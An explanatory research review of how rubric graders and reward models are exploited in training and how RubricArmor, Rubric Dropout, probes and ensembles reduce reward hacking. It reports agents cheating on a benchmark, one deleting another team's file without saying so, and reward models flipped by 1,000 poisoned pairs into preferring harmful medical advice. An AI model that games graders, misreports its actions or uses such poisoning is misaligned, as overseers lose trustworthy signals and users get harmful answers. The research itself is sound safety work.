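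This matters for the cheap graders because the policies trained with them were all Qwen models, and there was no random-reward run for comparison. On the harder medical prompts, LFM2 24B's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with those of the reference graders, yet the 8B policy's score rose from 0.16 to 0.21. Some of the improvement under better graders may also have come from something other than their judgement.

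### Good enough, yet exploited

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy trained on medical rubrics learned to exploit a weak grader, while Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues found that cheap graders often worked well. Both teams include employees of companies that sell training data (Scale AI for the first, Handshake AI for the second). Both findings could help sell that data, the first by warning about badly designed rubrics and the second by suggesting that grading can be cheap, so independent replication would be valuable.

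The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because a cheap grader isn't necessarily a weak one. Percentages from the two studies aren't comparable, because GPT-OSS-120B scored 92.1% in Mahmoud and colleagues' study and 82% in the other. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with their panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts, about nine points below GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 4 26B scored 79%, only about three points below GPT-OSS-120B's score in the same study. The best cheap grader was probably closer to Mahmoud and colleagues' strong grader than to their weak one.

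Exploitation and improvement can also occur in the same run. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, the policy's HealthBench score fell after step 200, as we would expect if the policy had found grader errors that it could trigger. If the errors had been random, GPT-4o-mini's error rates would give a $J$ of roughly 0.6, about the same as random flips with $p = 0.2$, and the policy should have kept learning slowly. By a rough calculation, the policy had trained on more than 25,000 prompts by step 200, counting repeats. The HealthBench runs with cheap graders ended after about 12,000, so they may have stopped before any such decline.

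Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues did not test for exploitation. Their reference graders also used the same rubrics as the training graders, so they could detect when an answer was wrongly credited with meeting a criterion, but not when it had a fault that the rubric omitted.

One possible symptom appeared in the finance and law runs, where the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off at the limit. A client would notice that immediately, but a rubric grader could still give full credit for every criterion met before the cutoff.

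## What reduces the exploitation of graders during training?

A policy exploits a grader by finding answers that score higher than their quality merits. Developers can remove some exploitable flaws from the rubric before training, change the rubric while the policy trains, or make the grader harder to fool. In tests so far, these methods have reduced exploitation but not eliminated it.

### Attacking the rubric before training

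A developer can look for a rubric's loopholes before the policy does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this search with a method called RubricArmor. It starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt, then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious fault, and names the fault.
2. The grader scores the answer. The attack fails if the answer gets less than full marks.
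3. A quality judge checks that the fault is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The grader scores the answer again. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the changes.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if three consecutive rounds produce no accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the answer got full marks until the repair added a check on the location.

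The researchers tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. Average accuracy at identifying the better answer, with half credit for ties, was 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt, 74.0% for those from the best competing method, and 77.1% for RubricArmor's. RubricArmor's average fell to 71.7% when the attacker didn't write out any answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers but didn't try to exploit the rubric.

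The gains were largest on tasks where an answer can be clearly wrong. Accuracy rose from 53.7% to 67.1% on reasoning problems, but only from 64.4% to 68.5% on ordinary chat, which is closer to hard-to-verify tasks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also report that RubricArmor gave the best training results in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policy models.

No person reviews the rubrics in this loop. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so the rubric will keep missing any fault that the model can't recognise.

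A repaired rubric can also catch a fault but penalize it too little, because the criteria have equal weights and a repair only has to bring the faulty answer below full marks. If a dangerous answer meets all nine original criteria and fails a tenth added by the repair, it scores 0.9 and still beats a safe answer that misses two minor criteria and scores 0.8.

Developers can also add penalties for known faults, such as false statements or padding. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RIFL that appends a fixed set of such criteria. This partly corrects the shortage of negative criteria in most rubrics, but only for faults that someone anticipated. The grader must also be able to spot the fault, so a penalty for wrong drug doses has no effect if the grader doesn't know the right dose.

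### Rewriting the rubric during training

A policy can develop behaviors that nobody predicted, so some developers revise the rubric during training. In online rubric elicitation, a language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and writes new criteria based on the differences. DR Tulu, an open model that writes research reports, was also trained on rubrics that changed along with the policy.

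Suppose a policy trained to answer medical questions begins closing its answers with praise for its own thoroughness. Earlier answers lack this praise, so comparing them with the new ones could reveal the habit, and a new criterion could penalise it before it spreads. But this works only if the model that writes the criteria classifies the habit as a fault. If that model rates self-praise highly, it may write a criterion that rewards it.

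Changing the rubric also makes progress harder to measure, because rewards at step 100 and step 500 come from different rubrics. Developers need a separate, fixed test to tell whether the policy is improving.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves. Yang, Guo and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, borrowed the idea from neural-network dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one.

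The reward is the usual weighted rubric score, with weights $w_k$ and verdicts $s_k$, plus a factor $m_k$ that is 1 for the criteria the software keeps and 0 for the rest:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Dropout's only setting is $f$, the fraction of criteria to drop, though at least three must remain. All answers to a prompt in the same step are scored on the same criteria so that their scores are comparable. The grader still judges the whole rubric in a single call, so dropout requires no extra grading.

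The table shows one step for the parent whose child has a fever, using six invented criteria of equal weight. One answer follows a template that would suit almost any medical question, while the other responds to this child's situation.

| Criterion | Template answer | Specific answer | Kept in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to work out the dose | No | Yes | Yes |
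| Advises offering drinks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is well organised | Yes | No | No |
| Uses clear language | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests seeing a doctor if worried | Yes | No | No |

The template answer wins by 4/6 to 3/6 on the full rubric, but the specific answer wins by 2/3 to 1/3 on the three criteria kept in this step. Across the 20 ways to keep three of the six criteria, the template answer wins in 10, loses in 4 and ties in 6. If these were the only two answers in the group, the average push towards the template would be 30% as strong as without dropout. An answer that met all six criteria would beat the template in 16 cases and tie in 4, so the push towards it would keep 80% of its strength. Dropout therefore favours answers that are better on many criteria, but on average it doesn't reverse a mistaken preference in the full rubric.

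Yang, Guo and colleagues give a related explanation based on noise. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies an answer's average advantage by $1-f$ and adds a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average. (This assumes that the software drops each criterion independently.) At $f = 0.5$, a four-point lead from a single criterion becomes either four or zero. A four-point lead from four criteria worth one point each averages two, with a standard deviation of only one. Learning a trick that satisfies one criterion should therefore be slower than learning to write a better answer. They present this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

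### Two judges

To detect exploitation, the researchers had two judges grade the same answers every 20 training steps. One, GPT-4o-mini, also supplied the training reward. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much and served only as the reference grader. The test prompts came from different datasets. Policies trained on RubricHub's medical prompts were tested on the harder part of HealthBench, and those trained on its science prompts were tested on ResearchQA, a test of questions about research.

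They tracked four quantities:

- the reference grader's score
- the gap between the training judge's score and the reference grader's
- the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference grader rejected
- the reward on the training task, calculated with the full rubric.

The last of these shows whether a remedy works only by slowing training. A judge with a constant bias would affect the size of the gap but couldn't make one score fall while the other rises, though a reference grader whose errors change with the policy could.

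Without dropout, the medical score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

The next table gives the reference grader's scores in per cent. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Best score, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% dropped | Late average, 50% dropped |
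|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late average in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the twelfth. The reward on the training task hardly changed, so the policies were not learning more slowly. For the 8B policy with half the criteria dropped, the share of wrongly credited criteria fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science.

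### Better answers or a slower decline?

Every late average with dropout is still lower than the best score without it. In these runs, stopping ordinary training at the right moment would have produced a better policy than using dropout and continuing to train. The difference is about one point for the 8B medical policy and ten for the 8B science policy.

Finding the right moment to stop training requires an independent signal, such as an expensive reference grader or the self-internalisation gap that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has neither, because it reduces the harm from stopping late.

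There is less evidence that dropout raises the best score a policy can reach. In medicine, the best scores with and without dropout were within one point of each other. In science, the best score with dropout ranged from 0.6 points lower to 3.3 points higher than the best score without it. The researchers trained one policy per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Dropout seems to do more than postpone the same decline. In 8B runs extended to two full passes through the training data, the policies with dropout stayed ahead of those without it. During the second pass in medicine, the policy with dropout scored 0.2 to 2.5 points higher than the policy without it at the same level of undeserved credit.

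At step 600, the ordinary 8B policy met 31.3% of HealthBench's criteria for taking the user's circumstances into account, compared with 44.0% for the policy trained with half the criteria dropped. The two were almost equal on communication. Late in training, the ordinary policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of its science answers hit the length limit.

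No people graded these answers. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, which makes the medical test more independent of the training rubrics, but the reference grader can't deduct marks for a fault that no criterion covers. Dropout can't remove a bias that affects every criterion. If GPT-4o-mini accepts vague hints as full statements throughout a rubric, a policy can exploit that whichever criteria remain. All the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so the benefit of dropout with a more accurate judge is unknown.

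Which criteria are dropped together also matters. If two criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped independently 50% of the time, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant, groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. Compared with dropping criteria separately, it improved the reference grader's score in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

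Dropping too many criteria is counterproductive. In medicine, dropping 60% of them lowered the 8B policy's late average by half a point compared with no dropout. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's answers differ, did even worse, at 27.0% compared with 28.2%. Criteria that the policy is starting to exploit also produce differing verdicts, so POW3R may strengthen the incentive to exploit them.

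### Changing the grader

A developer can also combine several graders in an ensemble. Suppose each of three graders wrongly credits 20% of bad answers, independently of the others. If an answer earns credit only when all three accept it, the ensemble credits just 0.8% of bad answers. But it also rejects more good answers. If each grader wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, again independently, the ensemble rejects about 14%.

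Real graders' errors aren't independent, because companies train them on similar text and similar human preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong graders, for example, made the same kinds of mistake. If every grader in an ensemble gives long lists higher scores, the policy can still learn to write long lists. According to the title of a 2024 paper cited by Yang, Guo and colleagues, ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for grading.

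For some criteria, a developer can replace the grader with a program. Code can count words, check that a required heading is present or test a calculation, and flattering prose can't change the result. Goel and colleagues penalized research plans over 750 words this way. But a program enforces only what it measures, so a policy can stay under a word limit by leaving out a necessary warning, and a grader that gives the warning little weight won't correct this.

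### How often finished agents cheat

These experiments used small policies, and companies publish little about how they protect the training of their commercial models. Tests of finished models offer some indirect evidence. On 1 December 2026, TechCrunch reported results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark of how often agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) cheat on ordinary work.

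The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

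Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table gives its own figures for the first four models and Faisal's for the rest.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
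| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 25 scenarios. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models could therefore be due to chance, but a gap as large as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 is unlikely to be.

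Cheating rates differ between models from the same company, which suggests that modern training doesn't inevitably produce a high rate. We can't tell from this which remedy helped, because the models differ in many other ways. Models may also cheat less when they suspect a test, which could partly explain the low rates.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

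Human inspectors and model judges can both miss cheating, so some researchers build the detection into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to a set of coding and command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The benchmark also tests whether warnings in the prompt prevent cheating, including cheating by methods the warnings don't mention.

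Both benchmarks measure actions that an observer can identify as cheating, such as editing a scorer. Padding a medical answer with easy points breaks no rule, so a model could score near zero on such tests and still have learned to write for its grader instead of the patient.

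## Can a model learn an internal representation of quality that matches human judgement?

The graders described so far judge an answer by producing a verdict in words or a trained score. Reward could also come from the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes the answer. If those numbers already differ between good and bad answers, a developer could turn them into a score and avoid most of the expensive judging. It is harder to tell whether such a score would measure quality or only how people are likely to rate the answer.

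### Activations and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, often thousands, called its *activations*, which depend on the token and the text before it. A model *represents* a property, such as whether a statement is true, if some pattern in the activations varies with that property. In the simplest case the pattern is a *direction*, a set of weights for which the weighted sum of the activations is high when the property is present and low when it is absent.

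A *probe*, the kind of small classifier that Xie and colleagues used in their grader, learns such a pattern from labelled examples. If $h$ is the list of activations, a basic probe estimates the probability of the property as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ is the direction and $b$ a constant. With only two activations, $h = (2, 1)$, $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the exponent's sum is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Training the probe adjusts $w$ and $b$ but leaves the language model as it was.

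A probe can be useful as a grader because a model may encode information that its answers don't express. Predicting text well requires tracking many facts about the text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which activations tracked a concept that the model described poorly when asked about it. Probes also need little extra compute, because running the model already produces the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

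### Rewarding corrections with probes

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used probes to reduce hallucinations (false statements in otherwise fluent text) in Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. This task is hard to verify because a typical long answer in their data contained about 65 names, dates, numbers and other checkable claims, each of which might need a web search.

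To get labels, they had Gemma write about 77,000 answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about five million claims from the answers and checked each one twice on the web. A claim kept its label only if the two checks agreed. Gemini found 23% of the claims unsupported. Gemma then had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, and 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

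The researchers trained four probes on these labels.

| Probe | What it predicts | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Which tokens form a checkable claim | Finding claims |
| Classification | Whether the claim is false | Flagging claims |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error | Reward |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right error | Reward |

During training, the policy writes an answer, and the first two probes flag claims whose estimated probability of being false is at least 70%. The policy then writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the correction or retraction probe scores them. The original Gemma also checks that each response is readable and specific, because the probes were not trained to measure those qualities. A response that fails this check earns zero reward or a small penalty. Retractions are easier than corrections, so their reward is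 capped at about 0.65, and an adjustable penalty steers the policy towards three corrections for every two retractions. Each response's advantage is calculated relative to its group, as in GRPO.

### Which model the probes read

During training, the probes use activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. If they used the policy's own activations, the policy could learn to raise its reward by changing those activations while its text stayed just as false. The frozen copy always produces the same activations for the same text, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

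The policy could still find wording that exploits the frozen probes, as other policies did with GPT-4o-mini, because a frozen model with a probe on top is still a reward model, with most of its weights fixed. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this in 360 training steps but accept that it might appear with further optimisation.

After training, the researchers tried the reward probes on the policy's own activations, which avoids keeping a second model in memory. The share of errors that the system fixed or retracted hardly changed. Training had apparently left the representations the probes use intact, as we might expect when the reward gave the policy no incentive to change them.

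### What the method achieved

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but that figure is for the policy and the probes together, which the table separates. "Inserted" means the system put each correction or retraction into the answer as the model was writing it. "Recorded" means the system saved them separately and left the answer unchanged. The 57% comes from the paper's detailed results.

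| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained policy without any probes | 10% |
| Trained policy, responses recorded | 31% |
| Untrained model, responses inserted | 31% |
| Model trained to imitate the labelled responses, inserted | 39% |
| Trained policy, responses inserted | 57% |
| Trained policy, best of 32 responses inserted | 58% |

Without probes, the policy's false claims fell from about 17.5 per answer to 15.8. It did not make fewer claims overall, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Inserting the responses accounted for 35 of the full 58 points, because a model makes fewer errors in the rest of an answer after a correction appears in it. Even the untrained model got more than half of the total benefit this way.

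The reward had a harmful side effect, which the headline figure subtracts but doesn't show separately. The probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The untrained model stood by such claims in 29% to 44% of cases, while the trained policy almost never did. Maintaining a claim earned no reward, so the policy learned to back down whenever it was challenged. In about 3% of answers, a bad response disrupted everything after it. In one answer about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy corrected a detail of the case, then claimed not to know the case at all, and kept discussing it while retracting each statement.

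Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's written judgement. For each flagged error, the untrained model wrote 256 responses. Picking one with the probes resolved 34% of the errors, compared with 22% when Gemma scored its own responses from 1 to 10 and 17% for a single response. They conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking that it can't express in writing. That may be true, but the two reward probes were trained on about 628,000 graded responses, and Gemma's written scoring wasn't trained on any. Training Gemma on the same data to give written verdicts would show how much of the gap comes from the activations. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's written scores hallucinated more than before.

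### Cost and the source of the labels

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that grading the same 9.8 million responses with Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, about 90 times as much.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. At the same price per search, grading the responses for the two reward probes would have cost about $23,000, and checking each of the five million claims twice, in batches of ten, would have cost about $35,000 more. With these included, the saving on a first run is closer to sixfold, or thirteenfold if a system graded by Gemini would also have needed the claim labels. Later runs could reuse the probes, so the saving would grow.

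Gemini also graded the final results, with the same instructions it had used to label the training data, so the 58% is only a reduction in claims that Gemini rejects. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand across the two labelling stages but report no error rate.

### What reward models value

Ordinary reward models also compute a score from activations, by multiplying the final-layer activations at the answer's last token by a set of weights. Researchers can therefore study which qualities of an answer raise the score, separately from how often the model predicts a rater's choice.

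In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in each model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two models from the same developer differed sharply. One ranked "LOVE" near the top, along with "sonder", a word invented in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. The other preferred "freedom". The first gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words and slurs, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also put words for minority groups, such as "blacks" or "homosexuals", near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared mainly in rejected answers during training, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves.

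To compare the models with people, the researchers used about 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher, drawn from some 7,500 Wikipedia items. The average Kendall's $\tau$ between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.29. Ignoring ties, two rankings put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs in the same order, so the models agreed with people on about 65% of pairs. They agreed with each other on about 78%, with a $\tau$ of 0.55.

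People ranked "Universe" first, but the average model ranked it around 320th, and five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th. The reward models tended to score common words higher, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were. This may be left over from the original training on text, which rewards predicting common words.

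The comparison is harsh because reward models learn to judge whole answers, and few people ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever. The website's visitors also saw pictures, answered a slightly different question and may not resemble the raters behind the training data. So a tau of 0.29 doesn't measure how well these models would judge an essay. The differences between the models are more troubling, because all but one ranked in the top 20 on the same reward model benchmark. If high accuracy on pairs of answers determined what a reward model values, these models should have agreed more.

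### Reversing a preference with 1,000 pairs

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested how easily further training can weaken a reward model's preference for sound advice. They continued training two leading open reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance. In each pair, the answer labelled as better gave plausible but harmful advice. For example, one pair concerned a two-year-old who had had a first seizure with a fever, and the answer labelled as better was that the child didn't need a doctor.

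The test pairs came from a different language model, to make it less likely that the reward models could succeed by recognising a writing style. Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. After training on medicine, it did so in 86% of pairs from the seven fields it had not seen, which included law, sport and home repairs, and the figure was 97% after training on finance. As a control, the researchers trained the same reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, and it then chose harmful advice in 9.5% of all test pairs.

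Puri and Prakash traced the change to the angle $\alpha$ between the last token's activations and the fixed direction that defines a high score. The reward is proportional to $\cos \alpha$, so a smaller angle earns a higher reward and an angle above 90° earns a negative one. In the original Llama-based model, the angle averaged 77.9° for sound advice and 92.8° for harmful advice, a difference of 14.9°. Politeness training shrank the difference to 1.2°, but sound advice still had the smaller angle. Training on harmful preferences also shrank the difference and then reversed it, leaving harmful advice with the smaller angle by 1.0° to 1.4°. After 10 of 63 training steps, most of the shrinkage had occurred but the preference had not yet reversed.

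The distinction between sound and harmful advice may have survived elsewhere in the network. In activations averaged over the whole answer, rather than taken from the last token, the angle between the two kinds of advice fell only from 28.8° to 22.5°. A model could still represent which advice is sound while giving it the lower score. No one has trained a probe on those activations to check.

A developer could easily miss the reversal. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the score fell only from 83.8 to about 79, still higher than the other reward model's score before any tampering. Accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions fell by 7 to 11 points but did not reverse, so the model had learned something narrower than a general preference for harmful responses. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on the altered reward model, so the damage it would do is unknown. Almost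 every result comes from a single run, and both reward models come from one developer.

### Can activations predict what training will change?

Training on one quality can change others, as it did when the polite control became slightly more tolerant of harm. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked whether activations could predict such effects before training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave. They trained separate copies of four open models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, then tested each copy on situations where two values conflict.

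Their measure is the share of the possible change that occurred. Suppose a model acts on honesty in 60% of the relevant conflicts, and training it on humility raises this to 70%. The model has gained 10 of a possible 40 points, so the score is 0.25. A fall from 60% to 45% would score −0.25, because the model would have lost 15 of its 60 points.

The direction representing each value is the difference between the model's average activations on answers that support the value and those on answers that oppose it. Two values are similar if their directions point the same way. These similarities had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with the changes that training caused, compared with 0.05 for similarities between written descriptions of the values. Comparing the text of example answers worked much better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as comparing activations. The highest possible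 score for this kind of prediction was about 0.89.

A developer who wants to reward tact could use this method to predict which other values might shift, but with a correlation of 0.45, many of the predictions would be wrong. The similarities between values were consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so different models seem to organise these concepts in much the same way. This doesn't show that they organise them as people do, because language models wrote the examples and scored the behaviour.

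### Learning a hidden judge's taste

Reward models learn preferences from tens of thousands of comparisons or more. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) at Fulcrum, a company that studies AI agents, tested how much an agent could learn from far fewer labels by choosing its own experiments. The agent had to discover what a judge of poetry liked. It wrote instructions for a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote poems from them, and the judge scored each poem. Each score used one label from a fixed budget.

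The judge was also a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which applied a hidden rubric based on the style of a poet such as Milton. To compare different rubrics, the researchers rescaled the judge's average score $S$:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{S - S_{\text{blind}}}{S_{\text{visible}} - S_{\text{blind}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{blind}}$ is the score without any guidance, and $S_{\text{visible}}$ is the score when the instructions come from a policy that can see the rubric. A value of 0 means the agent learned nothing useful, and 1 means it did as well as if it had read the rubric.

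In one run with the Milton rubric, the hardest of the five, Claude Fable 5 closed 91% of the gap using only about 480 of its 1,000 labels. It tried several broad styles, looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, and then tested features one at a time. Across all the rubrics, larger label budgets generally led to better scores. Fable 5 did best with small budgets but did not improve at the largest, 10,000 labels.

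These judges were easier to learn than a human reader would be. Each rubric added up points for separate features and gave partial credit, so a partly correct guess raised the score. A person's taste may not break down into features like that. Some of the agents, including Opus 4.6 itself, also came from the same company as the judge, so their standards for poetry may have been similar to the judge's from the start.

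An agent with this skill could help a developer find out what an expert values but can't explain. The skill would also help a policy discover what its grader rewards by mistake. These two uses were the same in the experiment, because a good poem was defined as one the judge scored highly.

### Good, or likely to be rated good?

A model trained on human ratings could learn to recognise good answers or to predict which answers people will rate as good. Both give the same result wherever the raters are right, so we can't tell from those labels which one the model has learned. Researchers treat this as the central problem in *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. They contrast a reporter that translates the model's internal representation with one that simulates what a human would believe.

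Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to use for a fungal infection in the mouth. One answer recommends miconazole gel, which some countries sell without a prescription. The other warns that miconazole can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding, and suggests asking a pharmacist for an alternative. The raters don't know about the interaction and prefer the first answer because it is more direct. The model's training data described the interaction, and its activations represent the danger.

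Let $q$ be the quality that the model represents in an answer and $a$ the approval it predicts. A probe might learn any mixture of them:

$$s = \lambda q + (1 - \lambda)\, a$$

If $q$ and $a$ are equal for every training answer, $\lambda$ has no effect on the score, and a pure quality probe ($\lambda = 1$) and a pure approval probe ($\lambda = 0$) fit the data equally well. The two probes give different scores only when $q$ and $a$ differ, as in the answer about warfarin.

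Raters' mistakes in the training data make this problem worse, because they lead training to favour the approval probe over the quality probe. Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons, choosing the better answer in 950 and making mistakes like the warfarin one in 50. Each probe assigns a probability of 95% to the answer it favours. On the 950 correct labels, each has a loss of about 49. On the 50 mistakes, the approval probe adds less than 3, while the quality probe adds about 150. The approval probe therefore has the lower total loss, and collecting more labels from the same raters would widen the gap.

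A model can predict raters' choices more accurately without representing quality any better, because it can use features such as length that don't in themselves make an answer better. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, and none exceeded a ROC-AUC of 0.74. Adding four simple measurements, including the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84.

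Prasad and colleagues have a partial reply. A large reward model can fit limited labels in many ways, some of which will fail on new answers. A small probe can fit them in fewer ways and has to rely on what the model already represents, which should favour a concept such as factual accuracy. But a model trained on human writing has also learned much about what people believe and approve of. A probe may find predicted approval just as easily, and training would favour it because it fits the labels better. Showing that a direction affects the model's behaviour wouldn't settle which of the two the probe has found, since a prediction of approval can affect behaviour as much as a judgement of quality can.

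A second approach is to limit what the reward can contain. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used Anthropic's document to write 329 criteria, and made the reward a weighted sum of scores on the 89 most relevant to their experiments. They estimated the weights from a model's rankings of answers, then changed any weight they considered a mistake. The estimated weights rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A grader measured sycophancy by comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. Penalising it made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training. In another test, the labels contained a gender bias. Standard reward models largely copied it, while the rubric-based reward passed on much less.

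This is the best evidence here that a reward can be better than its labels, but it works because someone could describe the fault. If none of the raters had known about a drug interaction, no one would have written a criterion for it. A general criterion for medical safety would help only if the grader recognised the danger.

Better-informed labels help more directly. In the warfarin case, a pharmacist's verdict would separate quality from approval. Web searches played a similar role in the hallucination experiment by giving Gemini information that Gemma lacked. Developers can't get such labels for work that no one is competent to judge, so they would have to hope that a probe trained on easier cases still measures quality on the hard ones.

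That hope can be tested where the truth is known. A researcher could train a probe only on comparisons that ordinary raters got right, then test it on comparisons that they got wrong and specialists later corrected. The probe's scores would match the specialists' judgments if it measured quality, and the raters' judgments if it predicted approval. Gaebler and colleagues ran the closest test to this, using biased labels, but they introduced the bias themselves and used written criteria instead of a probe. Passing the test would justify more trust in a probe on similar questions, though the test can include only mistakes that someone has already discovered.

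## Does agreement with human judges grow over time, and is it the right target?

Any grader trained on human ratings, including a probe, may learn to predict approval instead of quality. How much this matters depends on how closely graders agree with people, whether that agreement lasts, and whether approval is a good guide to quality. Agreement can change from one generation of models to the next, within a single training run, or over the years as people's standards shift. It may rise on one of these timescales while falling on another.

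### From one generation of models to the next

The cleanest way to compare old and new models is to give them the same test. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) tests whether judge models can pick which of two outputs human experts preferred, on tasks that involve images. For images generated from a written prompt, GPT-4.1 picked the experts' choice 65.8% of the time, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4o, from 2024, scores about 59%, and people score over 90%. Newer models generally agree more with people, but Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, was still well short of the human level. The human score is high partly because the benchmark keeps only pairs on which experts strongly agree.

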